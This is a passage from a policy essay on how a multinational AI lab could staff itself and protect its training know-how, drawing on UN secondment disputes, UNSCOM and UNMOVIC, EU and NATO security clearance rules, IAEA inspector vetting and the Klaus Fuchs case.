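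In May 1990 the tribunal ruled for the three. It held that a genuine secondment needs written terms that everyone has agreed to, and that the person must have a job to go back to, with promotion and retirement rights intact. The UN could produce no such terms, and one of the three had never had a job before he entered the UN's training course in Beijing. China therefore had no say over their contracts, and the Secretary-General had breached the Charter by deferring to it. The tribunal also dismissed the fear of political quarrels as speculation about people with spotless records. *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (Knox, 1991) reports that all three later received career appointments.

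Knox, who then worked for the US State Department, calls the Court's opinion in the Yakimetz case "poorly reasoned", and the Chinese case seems the better defence of independence. But the UN lost the Chinese case largely because of its paperwork. Knox notes that the UN usually recorded a secondment with only a line in the letter of appointment. If it had documented the secondments properly, the Secretary-General would have had to take China's decision into account. An AI lab that drafts its secondment agreements carefully could therefore give governments more control over their seconded staff than a lab that does not.

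The tribunal did not object to rotation itself. It thought the system could supply the UN with linguists while giving China experts whose training would be useful when they returned. Governments would also want the staff they second to an AI lab to return with useful training. The lab could ask governments to agree to a fixed term that they can't cut short, and to let it offer the secondee a permanent job afterwards. Those terms would have protected Yakimetz, but a government that lent an engineer to have her trained would resent losing her.

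Governments could also exert pressure through salaries. At the pay that Juijn and colleagues budget for, an engineer might earn several times as much as a minister in her home country. Her government could demand a share of her salary, or top up the pay of staff it considered helpful. The lab should ban both practices. Democratic members could also put pressure on their nationals. The United States, for example, screened the loyalty of its own citizens at the UN from 1953.

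### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC

The UN has used both seconded and directly employed staff for largely the same job. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created UNSCOM, a special commission to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In December 1999, the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC.

UNSCOM started with no staff, so it had to ask governments for people. The IAEA, which handled the nuclear inspections, could take most of its team from its own departments. Ewen Buchanan, who worked for UNSCOM and then UNMOVIC, described UNSCOM's arrangement in an interview for the Yale-UN Oral History (2001). Governments provided and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid the secretaries, accountants and travel clerks. An inspector from the British army stayed on the army's payroll and got roughly $100 a day from the UN for hotels and other local costs.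 Buchanan had already left the British Foreign Office when a former colleague offered him the job and said the Foreign Office would pay.

Secondment got UNSCOM moving quickly. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* records that the first team was in Iraq within two months of the commission's creation, and that many countries sent their best experts in the early years. Later, governments tended to offer less experienced people. UNSCOM also could not always get the same inspectors back for a second visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites their predecessors had already seen.

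In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work for its own intelligence purposes. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a second Post story in March reported that American technicians who installed and ran UNSCOM's equipment had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM did not know, and the intercepts were unrelated to its search for banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that the operation lasted three years and that the agents had posed as UN inspectors.

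The newspapers relied on unnamed officials, and both the American government and UNSCOM disputed parts of the story. A White House spokesman acknowledged the United States had gathered intelligence but said everything it did was to support UNSCOM. Richard Butler, then UNSCOM's chairman, said in a report archived by the Global Policy Forum that "we have never conducted spying for anybody".

UNSCOM had also been eavesdropping itself, which made it harder to distinguish its spying from others'. According to Time, the inspector Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, persuaded Israel's Mossad to supply scanners to intercept the radios and phones of Iraqi security units. Inspectors at first carried the scanners around the country in backpacks. UNSCOM had good reason to listen in, since it believed those units were hiding documents about Iraq's weapons programmes, but it depended on national intelligence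 agencies for the equipment and for help with the results.

An AI lab could easily become dependent in the same way. A member that supplied the security software, the data centre or the team that hunts for intruders could learn a great deal without recruiting a single researcher, even if all the staff were international civil servants.

UNMOVIC changed several things at once. Its *Basic facts* notes that its staff, unlike UNSCOM's, were UN employees. It bought most of its own equipment and used commercial satellite images. Only the chairman and one office received intelligence from governments, and intelligence could flow only towards UNMOVIC.

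| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Professional staff | On loan from governments, which paid them | UN employees on fixed-term or short-term contracts |
| First inspections | Within two months | More than two years after work began |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for all inspectors |
| Equipment | Mostly from supporting governments | Mostly its own |
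| Intelligence | Close cooperation with some governments | One way, from governments to UNMOVIC |

UNMOVIC could not begin inspections until Iraq let inspectors in in late 2002, so the delay is weak evidence about its hiring. In the meantime, it trained people and built a roster of inspectors from more than 50 countries. Once in Iraq, it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months. Its *Lessons Learned* concludes that fixed-term UN contracts are better than secondment, because people tend to assume that seconded staff are loyal to their own governments first. It also notes that the chairman could decline to renew a poor performer's contract.

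UNMOVIC lost some expertise through the change, keeping only around a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Few people have produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and most of them come from a handful of countries, so a commission that wanted wide geographic representation had trouble finding enough. During the inspections, UNMOVIC's field teams and its analysts in New York competed for the same experienced people.

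Direct hiring also gave governments something new to lobby about, because they could no longer send their own experts but could still try to keep out those of other countries. A contemporary analysis by the Washington Institute, a think tank, reported that some Security Council members sympathetic to Iraq were pressing Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, not to assign the most knowledgeable inspectors.

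The effect on intelligence is harder to judge. UNMOVIC admits that the one-way rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing information, since they got no feedback on its quality. But governments had also withheld information from UNSCOM for fear of leaks, and having so many seconded staff made it harder for UNSCOM to prove that it could keep information secret. It is unclear from UNMOVIC's account how much either commission missed.

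Not everyone thought the exchange was worthwhile. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said in evidence to the Iraq Inquiry that no earlier disarmament inspectors had arguably achieved as much as UNSCOM, and that the Council had nevertheless shut it down (*UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*). He was defending his own organisation, as UNMOVIC later defended its reforms. UNMOVIC also inspected so briefly that its lack of a similar spying scandal is weak evidence that those reforms worked.

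UNMOVIC was also less independent than its contracts suggest. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Arms Control Association put its roster at 383 experts, only 33 of them on the headquarters staff. The others became UN employees when UNMOVIC called them up, then presumably returned to their usual jobs, many of which must have been with governments. Their regular employers would still have decided their careers, despite a few months on a UN contract.

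### Choosing between secondees and officials

UNSCOM's record is the best argument for using secondees. Borrowing staff could give a new lab working teams within months. Secondees might also take the job more readily if they had a post to return to, and a government with its own engineers inside the lab would have better reason to trust that nobody was hiding a dangerous project from it.

Scarce skills are a weaker reason to use secondees in AI than they were in weapons inspection. Governments employed the world's experts on nerve gas and missiles, so they could lend them to inspection bodies. Most people who can train a frontier model work for private companies. A lab that relied on secondees would therefore borrow mostly from companies, as Petropoulos and colleagues' blueprint allows, and those engineers would return to firms that compete with one another and perhaps with the lab.

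Officials answer to only one employer, which matters most in jobs where a conflict of loyalty could do immediate harm, such as guarding the model weights, investigating leaks or deciding whether a model is safe to use. A member state's secondee, for example, would be poorly placed to investigate a leak to that state. A lab could reasonably reserve these posts for its own long-term employees and use secondees for research that it plans to share anyway.

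The choice between secondees and independent officials affects where training know-how goes more than how much of it leaves. A secondee takes what she knows to an employer everyone knows in advance. A fixed-term official may take it to whichever company pays best, possibly in a non-member country. Member states that see know-how as a benefit of membership should therefore prefer secondment, while those worried about leaks should prefer permanent posts, which keep people at the lab longest. Fixed-term contracts serve neither group especially well, although they are standard at the IAEA and ITER.

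### Immunity and the prosecution of leaks

International officials usually have functional immunity, which protects them from national courts for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, this covers nearly all UN staff. The most senior also have full diplomatic immunity. Non-employees on UN missions, such as UNSCOM's inspectors, have similar protection for their official acts. Employees of a contracted company normally have no such immunity, so under Forethought's design the people training the models would be answerable to national courts unless the founding treaty protected them.

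The immunity belongs to the organisation, and the Secretary-General can waive it. Under the Convention, the Secretary-General must waive it where it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. At an AI lab, the director would probably have this power, which could be awkward if the suspect came from the member that paid half the budget.

Immunity also protects staff from their own governments. In 1989 the International Court of Justice considered the case of Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert whose government had prevented him from completing a report for the UN. The court held that UN experts can rely on their immunity even against their own country, unless that country has made a valid reservation to the Convention. An engineer who refused to give the lab's secrets to her own government would need this protection.

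Immunity would be much less use to someone who leaked secrets. In 1978 the FBI arrested Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat, for trying to buy US Navy secrets. They claimed immunity, but a federal court in New Jersey held that spying was not part of their UN duties and convicted them. The United States exchanged them for Soviet dissidents the following year.

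A case at an AI lab could be less clear-cut, because describing the work to colleagues at home might be part of a secondee's job. Suppose she explains a training method at a ministry seminar and the lab later decides that she went too far. She could argue that she was acting officially. The International Court of Justice held in 1999, in a case about a UN expert in Malaysia, that national courts must give great weight to the Secretary-General's view on whether an act was official. A lab that gave its director a similar role would want written limits on what secondees may discuss, so that the director did not have to set them after a disclosure.

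No international court tries people for leaking an organisation's secrets. Staff tribunals deal with employment disputes, so the most they could do is uphold a dismissal, which would have little effect on someone who had already left. A criminal trial would have to take place in the host state, the leaker's home state or another country whose laws covered the leak. American espionage law clearly applied to Enger and Chernyayev because they sought American secrets, but a national secrets law might not cover information that belonged to an international lab.

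Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, has a solution to that problem. Article 194 of its treaty requires each member state to treat a breach of Euratom's secrecy rules as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and to prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction if the Commission or another member concerned asks. An AI lab's founding agreement could include the same obligation. It would work best against someone who sold secrets to an outsider. If an engineer took the know-how home to her own government, that government would be unwilling to prosecute her, and it might also refuse to extradite her, as many countries do with their own citizens.

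## How an international organisation gets its staff security-cleared

An organisation has to decide in advance whom to trust with secrets, because punishing a leak does not undo it. Most international organisations could not investigate their own recruits properly, because they have no police records, no intelligence service and no right to question a candidate's former neighbours. NATO and the EU leave the work to each member's national security authority, the government office that grants clearances to the country's own nationals and certifies those clearances to others.

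The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) sets out detailed rules for clearing staff of the Council's secretariat in Brussels. The European Commission has similar rules in *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015), under which its security office lets an official see secrets only after a member state has vouched for that person. NATO's security policy, C-M(2002)49, follows much the same procedure.

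The steps below follow the Council's 2013 security rules, which are due for replacement. The Council's Security Committee endorsed a new text in November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025), which the Council released with the draft text deleted. By October 2026 officials were drafting a declaration to accompany the decision, according to a register entry under the Austrian Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

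### One engineer's clearance

Suppose a CERN for AI adopted the Council's rules, and a Portuguese engineer who had spent the past six years in California applied for a job in its upper tier.

The lab would already have graded the post. The EU classifies information at four levels, based on how much damage its disclosure could do. At the lowest level, Restricted, disclosure would be "disadvantageous", and staff need only a briefing and a reason to see the material. They need clearance for the next level, Confidential, and above. Secret covers information that could cause serious harm if disclosed, and Top Secret covers exceptionally grave harm.

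Training know-how would be difficult to grade. A single technique might need only a Confidential marking, but under the rules a collection of secrets can need more protection than any one of them. An engineer who saw the work of many teams might therefore need Top Secret clearance even if every document she read had a lower marking. The rules also bar outside contractors from Top Secret information, so a lab that hired a company to train its models could not grade the training methods Top Secret.

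The engineer would fill in a security questionnaire, and the lab would forward it to the national security authority in Lisbon. Portugal would investigate her under Portuguese law and ask the American authorities for help checking her years in California.

Portugal would then tell the lab the outcome on a standard form. The best result is an assurance that "nothing adverse is known" that would call her loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability into question. The lab could then authorise her to see secrets up to a stated level, until a stated date.

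The lab would normally see this result and not the file behind it. It would not learn how many of her former colleagues investigators had interviewed, or whether an official had hesitated over an old debt. If Portugal gave its assurance, the lab could still turn her away. If Portugal withheld it, the lab could ask for clarification, but Portugal would only have to provide what its own law allowed. If Portugal then confirmed its refusal, the lab could not give her access.

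The process is simpler for a secondee, who must arrive with a valid certificate from her government showing her level of clearance and its expiry date. The organisation issues its authorisation based on that certificate.

Before seeing any secrets, the engineer would receive a briefing and acknowledge her duties in writing. She would have to report any suspicious approach, and even after the briefing she could see only what she needed for her work. For NATO secrets, the U.S. Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing* provides a sample script with the minimum that American agencies and contractors must tell people, and encourages them to add to it.

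National authorities review Top Secret clearances at least every five years and lower-level clearances at least every ten. If the engineer's renewal was late, Portugal could extend her clearance by up to 12 months, after which the lab would have to move her to work that did not require clearance. The lab itself could suspend her access if it learned of a risk. If Portugal withdrew its assurance and confirmed the adverse information, the lab would have to bar her from all secrets. When she left the lab, it would remind her that she still had a duty to protect secrets.

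### What investigators look for

| | Confidential and Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | The last five years, or since age 18 if shorter | The last ten years, or seven if investigators hold interviews, or since age 18 if shorter |
| Basic checks | Questionnaire, identity, past and present nationality, police and security records | The same |
| Further checks | Only where national law requires them | Finances, education, employment, military service and, where national law allows, interviews |
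| Longest gap between reviews | Ten years | Five years |
| Temporary access before the investigation ends | Up to six months, after preliminary checks | None |

Investigators look for espionage, terrorism and criminal convictions, as well as drug use, alcohol dependence and lies on the questionnaire. They also consider anything that could expose the person to blackmail or pressure, including relatives whom a foreign intelligence service could threaten. Where national law allows, they can look into the conduct of a spouse or close family member.

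These checks work best on someone who has always lived in one country. The five years checked for a Secret clearance would all fall within the Portuguese engineer's time in California, so Portuguese police records might contain nothing from those years. EU members must help one another with investigations, but the Council's rules cannot oblige the United States to help. AI researchers often move between countries, so a lab would face this problem with many of its best candidates.

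Dual nationals can be harder to vet. The EU rules reasonably list a non-EU nationality as a possible source of pressure, but investigators may be unable to check whether it is one in practice. If the engineer were also Brazilian, Portugal could ask Brazil about her but could not require an answer. The rules also do not specify which authority should investigate someone with two EU nationalities.

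An engineer from a non-member country may have no suitable authority to vet her. The EU procedure sends the questionnaire to the member state of which the candidate is a national, so a lab that hired an Indian engineer would have no obvious place to send it. The rules let a member state investigate foreigners if its own law permits, so the host state could do the vetting. But it would depend heavily on records in India, and it would then decide which outsiders the lab could employ. A lab that recruited worldwide, as Petropoulos and colleagues advocate, would therefore need a clearance procedure for staff from non-member countries.

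Some governments also lack a service that can carry out a full investigation. A small country joining an AI lab might have no experience of vetting engineers for frontier work, and its certificate would look the same as any other country's.

Even a competent investigation can miss someone who is already a spy. East Germany recruited Rainer Rupp as a student in 1968. He joined NATO's staff in Brussels in 1977 with a West German clearance and passed secrets to East Germany for years. Britain likewise cleared the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

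Vetting is even less effective against people nobody has recruited yet. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1985, mainly for money. No investigation at the start of his career could have found a crime he had not yet considered. Repeated checks did not catch him quickly either, since he passed two polygraph tests while spying.

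For a multinational lab, a bigger problem may be that the national security authority belongs to a government that wants the lab's know-how. Portugal would check whether the engineer was likely to help a hostile power, but would have little reason to object if she helped Portugal. The EU criteria concern associates who may threaten the security of the Union or its members, with an exception for contacts authorised as part of official duties. A secondee who regularly briefed her own ministry could therefore pass easily. Clearance can reduce theft by outsiders, but it does very little to control what the lab's member states learn through their own nationals.

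### How long it takes

The EU rules set no deadline for an investigation. They allow temporary access for six months and late renewals for twelve months, which suggests that the drafters expected long waits.

In late 2024, the main US clearance agency took roughly eight months to process a Top Secret case, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. More recent US figures should be treated with caution. *The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly Wrong* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found 63% of the official clearance statistics inaccurate or incomplete. One error in the processing-time figures ran from 2020 to 2024, so the eight-month figure may also be wrong.

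Delays remain a practical problem. The head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance as the agency tried to rebuild its workforce after cuts (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, September 2026).

A lab of 1,000 people with the IAEA's turnover rate would replace about 140 a year. If every replacement needed an eight-month clearance, around 95 recruits would be waiting at any time. Few engineers with an offer from an AI company would wait that long without pay. The lab could start them on lower-tier work, but the recruits it most needed for upper-tier work would then spend their first months away from it.

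AI might shorten the wait for clearance. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official of the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, who says the agency uses AI for "little tiny decisions" that it then brings to a human. This should help most with people whose records are already in government databases, and probably less with those whose records are on paper in another country or whose former colleagues an investigator has to find and interview.

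### How the IAEA protects secrets without national clearances

The IAEA handles sensitive information about nuclear plants, but its standard safeguards agreements do not require inspectors to have security clearance from their home governments. The agency recruits inspectors itself, and its governing board approves them. The government of the country to be inspected can then object to an inspector.

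Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, the Director General sends the country each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. The country has 30 days to say whether it accepts. Under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, the country has three months to object, and silence counts as consent. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the board.

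This gives the country whose secrets are at stake a say over who sees them, without letting inspectors' own governments control their careers. But the country can also use that say to obstruct the agency. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working there. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, condemned the move, but the inspectors could not go back.

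The IAEA relies on confidentiality rules to protect what it learns from inspections. It may pass this information on only in limited circumstances, and only staff who need it for safeguards work may see it. The Additional Protocol requires a stringent protection regime, including conditions of employment, rules for handling confidential material and procedures for breaches. The IAEA's board approves the regime and reviews it periodically.

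The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, grants clearances itself. It must notify a country at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about activities there. Employees also sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave.

These organisations are a useful precedent for a lab that wants to avoid national vetting, but their task is easier in one respect, because information about a plant belongs to an identifiable country, whose government can reasonably object to a particular inspector. The lab's knowledge of how to train models would come from all the members' engineers working together. If every member could veto anyone who might see that knowledge, a quarrel between two governments could stop the lab from hiring either country's nationals. A limited right to object, with an independent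 panel to decide disputes, would be safer.

The IAEA also inspects work that other people do, so an inspector may learn a great deal about an enrichment plant without learning how to run one. A multinational lab's engineers would have to know how to train a model, and they would still know how when they went home. Agreements to protect documents would therefore cover less of what the engineers knew than of what an inspector knows.

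### When the United States vetted Americans at the UN

Home governments can also use vetting to keep out citizens whose politics they dislike, as the United States did at the UN and its agencies from 1953.

The trouble began the year before, when a federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee investigated supposed communists among the UN's American staff. Several employees refused to answer questions, citing the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. The UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, asked three lawyers for advice and then dismissed staff who had refused. He also let the FBI work inside UN headquarters.

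On 9 January 1953, President Truman issued Executive Order 10422, which set up investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to. The government extended these investigations to other international organisations. Investigators checked government records and, in some cases, carried out a full field investigation. The test was whether there was "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government. Evidence of disloyalty could include sympathetic association with groups the Attorney General considered subversive.

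In June, President Eisenhower created a loyalty board to decide these cases. It sent its findings to the Secretary-General through the State Department, with as much explanation as security allowed. The findings were formally advisory, but an organisation that depended on American money had good reason to follow them. In 1954 even Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in the Middle East, had to defend himself before the board, which cleared him.

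The staff tribunals gave the dismissed employees some protection. In August 1953, the UN Administrative Tribunal ruled for eleven of the Americans Lie had dismissed, holding that relying on the Fifth Amendment was not serious misconduct. Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, refused to take back the four the tribunal had ordered reinstated, so they received compensation instead. The United States opposed paying the awards, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had no right to refuse payment. The employees had been dismissed for refusing to testify, mostly before the executive order, so the rulings did not test the order directly.

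Several American employees of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency in Paris, refused to cooperate with the US government's loyalty board, and the agency's American head, Luther Evans, declined to renew their contracts. They appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which ruled for them in 1955. It held that international officials had no duty to help a government investigate their loyalty to it, and that Evans could not use his position to carry out one member state's policy. In 1956, the International Court of Justice upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction.

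Tribunal victories did not end the screening, because the US government could still investigate applicants whom no organisation had yet hired. It called its findings advisory, but in practice an American applicant needed a favourable one. American courts eventually stopped the screening. David Ozonoff, a Boston University doctor who applied for work with the World Health Organization, challenged the loyalty test, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that it violated the First Amendment. In 1986, a federal court in Pennsylvania also ruled for William Hinton, an American writer on rural China, and the government then gave up the loyalty investigations.

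That took 33 years, in a country with independent courts and strong constitutional protection for political belief. A government without either could use vetting for political control indefinitely, and the organisation might never know. The EU's criteria still include disloyalty shown "by act or through speech", and support for organisations that use subversive or other unlawful means to change a government's policies. A fair investigator would presumably use these provisions sparingly, but an unfair one could use them to withhold an assurance from a critic of the government, and under the EU model the organisation would receive only the result.

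The American screening at least provided some reasons. An AI lab could require member governments to give reasons too, and could track how often each one refused its own candidates. If a government cleared civil servants quickly but regularly refused engineers from universities critical of it, these records might reveal the pattern even if no single refusal did.

### Appealing against a refusal

Under the EU rules, a candidate whose government refuses to vouch for her may ask the organisation to hear her. But the organisation may know little more than she does, and it must deny her access if her government confirms its refusal. She can challenge the investigation only under her own country's law. The organisation's staff can appeal against its decision to refuse or withdraw authorisation, first through EU employment procedures and eventually in the EU's courts. Those courts can examine the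 organisation's decision more easily than the national file behind it.

Rights of appeal vary by country. Britain has an independent appeals panel for employees and contractors who lose their clearance, but not for people applying for jobs. In the United States, many people can answer the allegations against them before an administrative judge, but courts have generally declined to review whether a clearance refusal was right since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

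Torsten Leander, a Swedish carpenter, lost a job at a naval museum in 1979 because of a secret police file he was not allowed to read. The file mainly concerned his left-wing political activities. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against him in 1987, accepting that Sweden had adequate safeguards. Ten years later the Swedish government admitted that he had never been a security risk and paid him 400,000 kronor.

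A lab would benefit from an appeals panel cleared to read national files. Governments would resist this, because a file can identify informants or reveal surveillance methods. They might accept a panel of judges from several member states that could read the evidence but not take it away, and could ask the government to reconsider. Even a non-binding opinion would give the lab's director some basis for keeping a good engineer in lower-tier work while the dispute continued.

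### How AI companies could vet their staff

AI companies face a similar problem but have no national security authority to support them. In a July 2026 article in Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel favour screening staff by conduct over nationality. They propose three levels of checks for American companies, depending on how much damage an employee's access could do.

| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
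|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Check of immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A fuller review, including substantive contacts with certain countries |
| Ability to move raw model weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and criteria adapted from US clearance guidelines, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability |

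Clearing only some staff is more practical than clearing everyone, and it would let most employees start work quickly. A multinational lab would probably need to apply its strictest vetting to anyone who understood a whole training run, even if they never handled the model weights.

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where state law complicates these checks. Under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry and get their written permission, and the person can request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

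Lyons is right that a report could tell a spy what investigators had noticed. But the right to a copy also protects people from mistakes and prejudice, as Leander's case shows, and the large majority of candidates will not be spies. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the state procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Congress could pair this change with an independent review of refusals, so that someone could correct a bad report.

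The other way around the problem is for the government to do the checking. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, was signed by President Trump in June 2026. It directs the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. These partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, as well as sharing intelligence about threats and improving data centre security. The 120-day deadline passed in early October.

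The memorandum does not guarantee any company a vetting service, define who would qualify for checks or create a right of appeal. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would help with the California law, but companies, much like the EU's institutions, would be acting on a judgement they could not examine. An employee might find the recommendation even harder to challenge, since the government could call it advisory, as it did with the findings on UN staff.

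If an American contractor ran a multinational lab, the offer would also give the US government a privileged role among the members. It could end up recommending which British, Japanese or German engineers should work on a project their own governments had helped pay for. The other members would need to agree to this in advance, or supply recommendations on their own nationals.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Its agenda includes vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities, but this is not among the ten priorities the participants rated most important. Those ten include partnerships between governments and AI companies, ranked sixth, and tamper-proof hardware for model weights, ranked eighth.

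That ranking is better suited to a company that mainly fears model theft than to a multinational lab that also wants to protect its training methods.

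## Klaus Fuchs and the clearance Britain gave him

In December 1943 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was already a Soviet spy, arrived in New York to help build the atomic bomb. Britain had assured the United States that he was trustworthy, and the Americans accepted this without investigating him.

The Manhattan Project is probably the closest precedent for a multinational lab whose members rely on each other's clearances. It was mainly American, but Britain sent a team of scientists to work on it under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. The agreement did not cover vetting, so the agencies running the project had to work out how to vet the British scientists.

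### What Britain knew

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to England the following year. In 1940 Britain interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to a camp in Canada, then let him return at the start of 1941. That May Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, asked him to join the British bomb project at Birmingham University.

The British authorities had a report that Fuchs was a communist, but it came from the Gestapo. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, Britain knew of the accusation in 1941 and had no way to check it. It was reasonable to distrust the Gestapo, which accused a great many people of communism, but its accusation against Fuchs was correct.

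MI5, the British security service, had its own doubts about Fuchs, but he got his clearance with Peierls vouching for him, according to *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), which traces the case through MI5's files. Peierls recalled that officials at first told him he could not tell Fuchs what the work was about, and that he explained why this was impractical (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*). A critical blog post, Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, argues that Peierls later played down how well he had already known Fuchs.

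Either way, Peierls was a poor choice for a reference. He could judge Fuchs's physics better than almost anyone, but he was short of help because most good theorists already had important war work.

Security officers were also mainly looking for people who might help Germany. The Soviet Union became Britain's ally in June 1941, and a communist refugee from the Nazis must have seemed a small risk. Kassimeris and Price note that a significant number of scientists with similar politics got clearance during the war.

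In the summer of 1942 Fuchs signed a secrecy undertaking and became a British subject. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, a summary of MI5's file, dates his first offer to the Soviets to 1942, while Soviet records suggest August 1941. He later told an MI5 interrogator that he took his oath of allegiance seriously, but that he was free to follow his conscience if circumstances in Britain came to resemble those in Germany in 1932.

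### What the Americans checked

According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that Britain clear the scientists it sent, many of whom were refugees. The Joint Committee found that Groves's staff received written assurances that Fuchs was loyal and trustworthy. The staff did not ask about the evidence, because Britain was a sovereign country. In a 1946 letter about another British scientist, Groves wrote that it was "not practicable nor was it our custom to look behind the approval" of British intelligence. He therefore knew about as much as an EU institution does today when a member state sends it an assurance without the vetting file.

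The FBI did not investigate Fuchs either. In April 1943 it had agreed with the army not to investigate the bomb project's staff unless military intelligence asked for help. In March 1944 the FBI asked about the British team and received Fuchs's name. That August the army told it that he was moving to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, but never asked it to investigate him.

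The Americans did vet Joseph Rotblat more closely. He was a Polish physicist on the British team who had refused to take British or American nationality. According to the blog Nuclear Secrecy, Groves accepted him only after interviewing him personally and hearing from James Chadwick, the head of the British team. Fuchs had become British the year before he arrived, which may have spared him the same questions.

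Accounts of what Britain did, and what it told the Americans, conflict:

- Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament in 1950 that Britain had made all the proper inquiries, and that only the methods of a police state could have exposed Fuchs.
- Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, assumed that the British had not known about Fuchs's politics, according to the 1950 newspaper report *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*.
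- Groves wrote in his memoir, years later, that he no longer believed Britain had investigated Fuchs at all.

None of these fits MI5's files well. MI5 had looked into Fuchs more than once. When a British official asked about him in January 1944, MI5 replied that he would be safer in America, away from his friends in England, and advised against mentioning his politics to the Americans. A CIA review of Nancy Greenspan's biography *Atomic Spy* reports her judgement that Britain wilfully ignored Fuchs's communism and then withheld its concerns from US officials. "Wilfully" may be harsh for 1941, when the evidence was thin. Britain's silence in 1944 is harder to excuse, because the Americans were relying on its assurances.

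Fuchs nearly didn't go to Los Alamos. *Letter From Chadwick to Peierls, about Klaus Fuchs* (Chadwick, 1944) shows that Chadwick wanted him back in England to work on separating uranium, and that Fuchs agreed he could contribute more there. Chadwick feared that refusing an American request for Fuchs would damage relations, so he asked Peierls to tactfully prevent one. Fuchs went to Los Alamos anyway, for reasons that remain unclear. Chadwick was concerned with where Fuchs would be most useful and how the Americans would react, so even this disagreement did not lead anyone to reconsider Fuchs's clearance.

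### The warning from Montreal

Allan Nunn May, a British-born physicist and secret communist, was the first British atomic spy to be exposed. He joined the British project in 1942 and moved the next year to the joint British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Britain had vouched for him too. In 1945 he gave a Soviet officer a written report on atomic research and small samples of uranium.

Nunn May visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times in 1944. Groves turned down a fourth visit in the spring of 1945. Groves did not suspect him, but Nunn May had already learned more there than any other British physicist, and Groves disliked one visitor knowing so much. Refusing the visit limited the damage without anyone having to identify a spy.

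Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with papers that exposed Nunn May. Nunn May confessed in February 1946 and received a ten-year sentence three months later. MI5 then reviewed its records on atomic physicists who were foreign-born or thought to be on the far left.

Fuchs had by then returned to Britain to head the theoretical physics division at Harwell, the new atomic research centre. Its security officer, Henry Arnold, raised concerns about him in late 1946. MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947 but found no evidence of spying. Kassimeris and Price explain that he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

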